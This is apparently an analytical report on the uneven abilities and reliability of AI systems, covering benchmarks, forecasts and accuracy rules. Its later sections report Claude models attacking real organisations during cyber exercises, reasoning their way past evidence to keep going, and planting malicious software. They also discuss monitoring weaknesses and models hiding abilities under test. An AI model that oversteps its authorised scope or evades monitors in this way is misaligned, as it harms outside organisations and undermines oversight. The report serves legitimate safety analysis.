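| Law firm's work | 4.6% | 12% |
| Research company's work | 17.8% | 12% |

The benchmark ranks System A first. System A is the right choice for the law firm, but the research company would get almost 50% more errors with it than with System B. If the company could see the results for each type of task, which an overall score does not show, it could use System A for letters and contracts and System B for charts, which would lower its error rate to 9.4%.

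Gans therefore asks providers to report performance by task category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights. How much this helps depends on the categories. System A's 24% error rate on charts could combine 4% on bar charts with 44% on an equal number of maps. A company that reads only bar charts would then reject the system because of its errors on maps. Demand ratings like those of Zhou and colleagues could help providers choose categories that separate the tasks a system can do from those it can't.

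## How observers explain the mixed record

Few people have results for each type of task when they decide which tasks to give an AI system. Most see it do one thing well and guess from that what else it can do, as they would with a person.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to guess whether it will answer others correctly. Their *human generalization function* gives the probability a person assigns to the model answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question, *x′*.

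In their online survey, participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, and the researchers collected 18,972 such judgements. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led nobody to revise their estimate, so later rounds favoured pairs that were likely to prompt a revision.

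The revisions were fairly predictable. A small language model trained on the survey predicted which pairs would change someone's mind with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the answer shown was right. But people's expectations often didn't match what models could do. For example, participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that a model would get a basic arithmetic question right. Llama 2 70B, a Meta model, solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong.

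Such mismatches can make a better model worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. Users give the first model only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. They trust the second with all three subjects, and if the questions are evenly divided, it gets a third of them wrong. But it also answers more questions correctly, so which model serves users better depends on how much harm errors do.

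The researchers compared eight models of the time with predictions of what people would expect of them. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 against the best model's 0.392. Because the gap was small and the comparison used only 500 pairs of questions, this is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. The low scores of all eight models are more informative, because with errors weighted so heavily, they imply that people would give a model about a 60% chance of success on the questions it was going to get wrong.

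### When consultants relied on GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues) introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" and describes an experiment that shows what can happen when people act on such expectations. The paper first circulated in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2026. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on 18 product-development tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. The others had to use figures and interviews to solve a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4.

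Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some advice on writing prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product tasks: quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Business problem: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem: coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
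| Business problem: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the business problem, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and wrote more coherent answers than those without it, but their answers were wrong more often. Coherent writing is normally a sign of careful thought, so a manager reading these answers could easily have trusted the wrong ones. The advice on prompts did not help, although the small difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. The experiment included only one problem of this kind, so it can't show how often AI makes consultants worse.

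Both studies used models that companies have long since replaced, and people's expectations may have changed with experience. Many users now know that AI makes mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern. But worrying about errors in general doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

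### Real ability, unevenly spread

Andrej Karpathy, who coined "jagged intelligence", thinks people disagree about AI partly because they use different products for different work. Wallstreetcn's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, a Chinese news report, summarises his posts from April and October 2026. In them, he says OpenAI's free voice mode failed when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash, while the company's best paid coding system could spend an hour reorganising an entire codebase. He estimates that one to two billion people occasionally use free chatbots and about 20 million use the best commercial models heavily for technical work, and he thinks the two groups are talking past each other.

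Karpathy gives two reasons why models are better at some tasks than others. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, as it can for code and proofs but not for advice or conversation. Companies also concentrate on the skills that earn the most money. If he is right, models should be strongest at tasks that are easy to check or profitable. The mathematical and software results of 2026 fit this prediction well. The fall in factual error rates also fits, since a program can check short factual answers too.

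The theory works less well within mathematics. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) discusses ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that OpenAI had just solved. Gowers noted that models can prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples. But he doubted that they were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because their speed would then have produced many more results. OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts two months later, which weakens that argument. Gowers's stronger point is that he could not find a crisp description of the problems that suit models. Checkability can't provide one, because a computer can in principle check a proof in any branch of mathematics.

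Models can also fail at something a program could easily check. Mineault and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but the positions they set up were often illegal. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, kept repeating its failed approach even though it could have checked the positions with a chess library that the app already used. Mineault and colleagues blame gaps in the training data. People's writing records the results of their thinking but much less of how they notice and correct their own mistakes, so models have few examples of self-correction to learn from.

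Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who worked on the consultant experiment, also believes that AI ability is real and uneven. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he argues that Claude Fable 5.2 is almost an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they do on a computer. He asked it to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the result, and neither did several other AI systems. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", the second was childish, and Fable identified neither problem until he complained.

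Mollick goes too far in concluding that the unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Fable 5.2 still made elementary mistakes in Humanity's First Exam, and Fable 5.1 gave many wrong answers in AA-Omniscience. In the Auden project, Fable could read the sources and used other agents to check its claims against them. Mollick's conclusion may hold for projects with that much checking, but it doesn't hold for a model that answers from memory or interprets a picture.

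The claim that AI ability is uneven fits almost any result, so it is testable only when combined with Karpathy's reasons for the unevenness. Those reasons would look doubtful if models improved as quickly at giving advice as at programming, or if models stayed weak in a profitable field with easily checked results despite heavy training.

### Capability ahead of reliability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on whether a system works consistently. In the 2026 paper, they and their co-authors borrow four requirements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable agent should behave the same way each time, keep working despite small changes in its instructions or tools, identify when it is likely to fail, and do limited harm when it does.

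Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were.

Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately in customer service and almost not at all on GAIA. Agents often completed a task on one run and failed it on the next, and many were sensitive to rewording. However, the newest models were clearly better calibrated and broke fewer rules, such as those against issuing an incorrect refund.

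These findings could explain why AI is more useful in some settings than in others. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, but a poor choice for unattended work. Programmers review what coding assistants write, which has helped those products spread despite their errors. Mathematicians can similarly check proofs with Lean, so the proofs of 2026 are compatible with the claim that reliability lags behind capability.

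Whether reliability has really improved so little depends on how one measures it. Rabanser and colleagues want a measure that is independent of accuracy. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and then average this quantity over all the tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs score only 0.36. An agent that always completes the same 50 of 100 tasks and always fails the rest would have a consistency of 1. So would a successor that always completes the same 90 and always fails the rest, although it fails a fifth as often. The real agents' results did vary between runs, but consistency can still stay flat while users see far fewer failures. That would fit the steep growth in METR's 80% time horizons.

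Some users already consider the newest models reliable. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, writes that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 can "reliably do weeks worth of human work when properly guided and harnessed". Neither model was in the Princeton study, so both may be more consistent than the agents it tested. But Mollick describes successful projects without saying how many attempts failed, and the guidance he mentions lets a person catch mistakes.

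The position would be wrong if repeated tests of current agents showed consistency rising as fast as accuracy. The claim that unreliability limits AI's practical effects needs a separate test because, as Mollick argues, slow-moving organisations could also delay those effects. If companies were slow to adopt even agents that had proved reliable on the companies' own work, unreliability would not be the main obstacle.

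The fall in factual error rates also suggests that any lag in reliability need not be permanent. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and rule-following improved because developers trained for them. Consistency might improve too if developers trained for it.

### Success without understanding

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks the models lack a real grasp of what they are doing. In *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023), he discusses a model that still made multiplication mistakes after training on 50 million arithmetic examples. He concludes that however much data such models receive, "they still don't truly understand multiplication".

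Three years later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed general intelligence. He gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance over several months. The work also relied on Lean and its library, Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the proof to the 1997 victory of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

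Marcus's best argument is that the checker may account for much of the success that people credit to the model. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields. Karpathy agrees about where models are strongest, so the two differ mainly about how much one can infer from those strengths about performance in other areas.

The comparison with Deep Blue is weak, however, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general-purpose model. Mollick had Fable 5.2 turn a small USB keyboard into a games console and plan a business using the public agendas of 201 local governments. He chose these demonstrations himself, so they don't show how often Fable would succeed at such work.

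Marcus's point about human guidance also applies less to OpenAI's October results, since most of them came from a single prompt. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence or might have "no generality whatsoever", and that it was almost impossible to tell which from the initial report. His criticism of the report is fair, even though the proofs are sound.

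Marcus's explanation, a lack of understanding, is a poor one for invented facts. Understanding birthdays better, for example, would not help anyone work out a stranger's birthday. Chen and colleagues' model also gave far fewer false answers after a change in its training rewards, with no sign that it had learned more. Marcus's explanation is more plausible for mistakes in reasoning, such as advising someone to walk to the repair shop and leave the car at home.

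If the models' success is shallow, they should do much worse when a problem departs from its familiar form. The evidence is mixed. GPT-5.4 still did well when researchers scrambled the text of competition problems, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did much worse on software tasks after testers altered them. Large gains on unfamiliar work in fields with no automatic checker would be stronger evidence against Marcus's view than a proof of another theorem.

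### Errors as passing defects

People who focus on today's errors may underestimate how soon models will overcome them. The best evidence that people have underestimated AI comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
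|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
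| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18. Todd also recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthroughs in mathematics. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

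Forecasters often underestimated AI progress, but less universally than Todd's title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Forecasters in the same survey were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, but fairly close on most of the other tests.

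Todd's record also doesn't show that attention to errors caused the low forecasts, and he gives two other reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he was unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a number between the faster and slower trends. He also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. When progress follows a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

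Rising capabilities do not prove that errors will disappear. Many of the failures that people mocked in 2024 are gone, and Astra had a much lower hallucination rate than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience. But OpenAI's o3 gave more correct answers than o1 and also made more false claims. Humanity's First Exam found new elementary failures in 2026, although its designers were looking for them. A fairer test would give each new model the same representative sample of everyday questions. If error rates stopped falling while capabilities kept rising, it would be hard to call the errors temporary.

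Todd and most other forecasters were wrong about what AI could do, but they correctly predicted that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The limited economic effect fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's view that unreliability holds AI back and Mollick's view that organisations are slow to adapt. However, the companies' revenue shows that many customers already find imperfect systems worth paying for.

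### Disagreements about facts and about "understanding"

Better data could settle several of these disagreements. Researchers could test whether progress in mathematics carries over to fields without automatic checkers, or whether the newest agents give consistent results. OpenAI could publish the number of problems its system failed to solve. More data would not settle other disagreements, because people mean different things by "understanding".

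Understanding sometimes means being able to apply an idea correctly in new situations. Researchers can test this, as Mancoridis and colleagues did when they asked models to use concepts the models had just defined. If Marcus means that a model will misapply multiplication to unfamiliar numbers, a model that always multiplied correctly would refute his claim. But he might still deny that such a model understands multiplication, as most people would deny that a pocket calculator does. In that case, more test results could not change his mind.

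Other observers use "thinking" to mean thinking as people do. Norman Lewis, in spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), argues that even the most advanced models can't "think", "reason" or "hallucinate" as humans do. Models do learn and compute differently from people, but this alone doesn't predict how often they will be wrong, since a calculator also multiplies differently from people and is far more accurate.

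Mathematicians often use "understanding" to mean something people gain from a proof. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", rather than theorems by themselves. According to Marcus, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 250,000 pages. It could be entirely correct and still leave mathematicians with little idea of why the hypothesis is true. That gap in people's understanding would exist regardless of whether Claude understands.

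In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to OpenAI's October manuscripts on similar grounds. Nearly fifty years ago, they argued with Alan Perlis that mathematicians accept a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and generalising it. They now call the mass release of machine-written proofs "industrial pollution" because it separates solving problems from understanding the solutions.

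Part of their objection, however, is a prediction that mathematicians won't have enough attention to separate good work from bad in the flood of manuscripts. Researchers could test this by tracking how many of the results other mathematicians check, simplify and use. Formal verification should reduce the problem, but mathematicians would still have to decide which proofs were worth understanding.

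## Rules that turn on what a system can do at its best

Someone who wants to use a model to cause harm doesn't care whether the model understands what it is doing. It also may not matter much that the model is usually wrong, as long as the person can try again and recognise a success.

Suppose a model gives a working answer to a harmful request on 5% of attempts. That success rate would be useless to a company using a model to read invoices. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts (pass@k) is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for 10 attempts, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100.

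The model's errors give more protection when success is hard to check. If a plan has five steps, each with a 5% chance of success, someone who can check each step before starting the next needs about 100 attempts on average. Someone who can check only the finished result has to get all five steps right in the same try, which has a chance of about one in 3.2 million.

Retrying doesn't help when a model's errors are mostly on tasks it always fails. Testers therefore learn more about misuse by running each dangerous task many times than by running many tasks once.

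A company that runs its own model can also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting the user blocked before an answer appears, a user of the 5% model has about a 31% chance of succeeding before being blocked. With a model that always succeeds, the chance would be 90%. So unreliability makes monitoring more effective, but this protection disappears when people can download a model and run it on their own computers.

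### What the legal triggers measure

Laws against severe harm mostly select models by their power or the resources behind them, whereas accuracy duties concern how often a system is wrong. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 use these triggers:

| Law | Trigger | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "High-impact capabilities" | Ability relative to the most advanced models |
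| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ computing operations in training | Resources used to build the model |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Seven criteria, including benchmarks | Size, training data, computing, types of input and output, ability and number of users |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training | Resources used to build the model |
| SB 53, main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million as well | Size of the company |

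The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. The definition doesn't settle whether one success in a hundred attempts counts as a capability.

The computing threshold is much easier to apply. A common estimate of the operations used in pretraining is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold but about an eighth of California's. The total doesn't measure which abilities the model acquired, and a search tool or a thousand retries can improve the model's results without adding to the total.

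The EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no such risk, but the company would have to convince the European Commission of the model's limits. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The annex mentions benchmarks, autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks and access to tools, but it names no particular benchmark and sets no pass mark. It also lists the number of users, so the Commission can consider a model's reach as well as its ability.

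Companies must test their models in this class, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on large developers, which must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law determines which companies these duties cover but lets those companies decide which capabilities matter and how to measure them. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological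 weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A model could pose such a risk even if it failed on most attempts.

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. The main bill is the Frontier Act, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It also says the draft would have overridden much state law. Anthropic said it would change the wording on state laws.

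According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model under this draft bill only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This test is far harder to meet than a computing threshold, because officials would need evidence of what the model could do and that harm was imminent, and the company would hold most of that evidence.

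### Safety arguments based on what a model cannot do

If a model can't do something dangerous under any conditions, a user can't make it do so by retrying. But such a limit is hard to establish, because a failed test shows only that the model failed on that occasion.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a dangerous task 20 times and it fails every time. A model with a 5% success rate would produce this result 36% of the time. The evaluator needs 59 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out 1% or more. Even then, the result applies only to that task under those conditions. A user with better tools or instructions might still get the model to succeed.

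In June 2026, METR (2026) ran into a related problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. It also misread some detailed instructions and, on a separate research task, chose poor measures of success. Despite these mistakes, METR could not set an upper limit with the tasks it had. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

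Two months later, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks from its models as of 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A model is *misaligned* if it acts on aims or tendencies that its developers did not intend. The report's first claim in its argument is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without being caught. The report acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that they could change suddenly as models grow.

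In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

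The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

Their two main findings are consistent, because a model may be misaligned and still pose little risk if it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But a safety case that depends on limited capability has to be made again for every stronger model, even if nothing else has changed. If the time horizons of the best public models doubled every 3.6 months, they grew by about 85% between the report's cut-off date and METR's review. This growth gives an idea of how quickly such a safety case can go out of date, although time horizons don't measure the ability to do harm unnoticed.

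METR had already used this kind of argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where it agreed that the risk was low partly because Claude Opus 4's capabilities were limited. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low.

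METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the same kind of risk for the July models, this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold gives little warning if well-informed evaluators can't tell whether a model has passed it.

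Outsiders are in an even worse position. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

### When a capable model misjudges its situation

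Errors can also make a capable system more dangerous, because it may apply its skills in the wrong place. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each.

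The models misjudged their situation in different ways:

- **Claude Mythos 5** repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. It put harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- **An internal research model** spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns from points in the same record it continued the attack.
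- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, since the company had the same name as the fictional target.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has not yet studied in the same depth.

When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it treated them as closer to operational failures and said the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later decided that this account was too simple. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier part of the record, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5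 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. A false belief therefore only partly explains Mythos 5's behaviour. Opus 4.7 responded better to correction, attacking much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

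The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. If each future run independently carried the same risk, the chance of at least one such case in ten runs would be 90%. The calculation is the same as for misuse, but here the repeated attempts come from ordinary use rather than from someone trying to cause harm.

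Neither set of incidents shows how often models behave this way in everyday use. The models were carrying out cyberattack exercises without the safeguards that Anthropic's public products normally have, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack anything. It also searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, although in most of those runs the model probably never had the same opportunity.

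In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's checks before release had not detected the problem, and the company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Some of its monitoring would have failed too, because Mythos 5's reasoning led one automated monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

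### Tracking the peaks and the floor

Separate scores for hacking and judgement would have described Mythos 5 better than an overall score. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues had warned of this kind of system, which has superhuman skill in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. They recommend that developers and governments track both a model's peaks and its *general floor*, its basic level of ability across all kinds of task.

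Companies already use safety frameworks to look for peaks in dangerous fields such as biological weapons and hacking. Morris and colleagues argue for also following the floor because most catastrophic acts need several skills at once. Someone preparing a biological attack must be able to plan and solve problems as well as understand biology, so a model with one exceptional skill may be of limited help. They also expect a higher floor to make new peaks more likely. But following only the floor would leave governments unprepared for a sudden peak. If models became much better at finding software flaws, for example, power grids and banks would need time to strengthen their defences.

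The link between the floor and future peaks is still a hypothesis, and Morris and colleagues call for research on how uneven ability relates to actual risk. Developers can also create a peak by training a system heavily in one field, perhaps with little change in the floor.

They suggest that very uneven systems may be safer in one respect, since they depend on people to make up for their weaknesses. The incidents give some reason to doubt this. The models were poor at judging where they were, but they still worked for many hours without human help. A weakness makes a system depend on people only if it stops the system from continuing.

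Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index would be a poor legal trigger, because a single number can hide the one ability that matters. Suppose a profile covers ten skills, each scored in standard deviations above the human average:

| Model | Cyberattacks | Translation | Each of the other eight | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
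| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Models A and B have the same average and the same index, but A is exceptional at cyberattacks and B at translation. Model C has the lowest index but is probably the most dangerous of the three, because it matches A's skill at cyberattacks and is better at everything else. If the index caps scores at 3, A could become far better at cyberattacks without any change in its average or index.

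Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the index loses detail and intend it to accompany the full profile. The profile can also hide a peak if its categories are too broad. For example, a single score for "programming" would not distinguish skill at breaking into systems from skill at building them. Regulators would need a separate entry for each dangerous ability, with scores that reflect many attempts and the best available tools. They would also have to decide in advance which abilities to list, but the incidents involved a situation that Anthropic had not thought to test.

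The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also describes AI capabilities as "jagged", because systems achieve gold-medal results in mathematics but fail at some seemingly simple tasks. It warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform or what risks it will pose in use, and that models have become better at detecting when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test could behave more cautiously than usual or hide what it can do, and so seem more limited than it is. In the Anthropic incidents, by contrast, the models mistook the real world for a test.

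## Rules that turn on how often a system is wrong

One success in a hundred attempts can matter to a regulator worried about misuse. Consumer protection, product rules and liability deal more with failures. They depend on how a system usually performs in the use its seller describes, or on what it did to the person it harmed.

A high score on a hard test doesn't establish how often a system makes mistakes in the job it is used for, or whether it made one in a particular case. A university could buy an admissions tool built on a model that proves new theorems, and the tool might still misread grades from foreign schools. The university needs to know how often the tool misreads them, and a rejected applicant wants to know whether it misread hers.

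### The EU's accuracy duty

Article 15 of the EU AI Act makes accuracy a legal duty only for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives university admissions as an example. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it important questions.

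Providers must design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also declare the accuracy level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum figure. Its preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods but doesn't have to prescribe any. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act also doesn't clearly define accuracy.

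In practice, then, the provider picks the metric. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for* gives the example of a declared F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For an admissions tool, precision is the share of recommended applicants who are suitable, and recall is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool recommends. A tool with 99% precision and 84% recall has an F1 of 0.91, and so does one with 84% precision and 99% recall. The first overlooks 16 of every 100 suitable applicants and the second overlooks one. Applicants would much prefer the second, but they could not tell from the declared score which tool the university had bought.

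They may not see the score anyway, because the instructions go to the organisation that uses the system. The declaration still has some force. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded, customers will configure the system around the declared score, authorities can test against it, and any later decline becomes a documented departure from it.

The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. It was due to start in August 2026 for the Annex III uses, but changes to the Act that year delayed it.

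### An advertised figure of 98%

American consumer law already covers accuracy figures that companies advertise. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude.

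Independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose content. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025) quotes the complaint, which compared this to a coin toss. Workado had said it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to work well only on academic text. A figure of 98% would therefore have misled someone checking a blog post even if it had been true of student essays.

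The complaint relied on section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It also expects advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates to 28 August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the tool's accuracy unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them.

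What counts as such evidence is still unclear. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to include information about how a company trained and tested its model (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025). The order also sets no minimum accuracy, so Workado could keep selling a tool that was right 53% of the time as long as it didn't advertise a higher accuracy. This kind of rule penalizes false figures, and a company can avoid it by publishing no figure.

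### Invented citations in court

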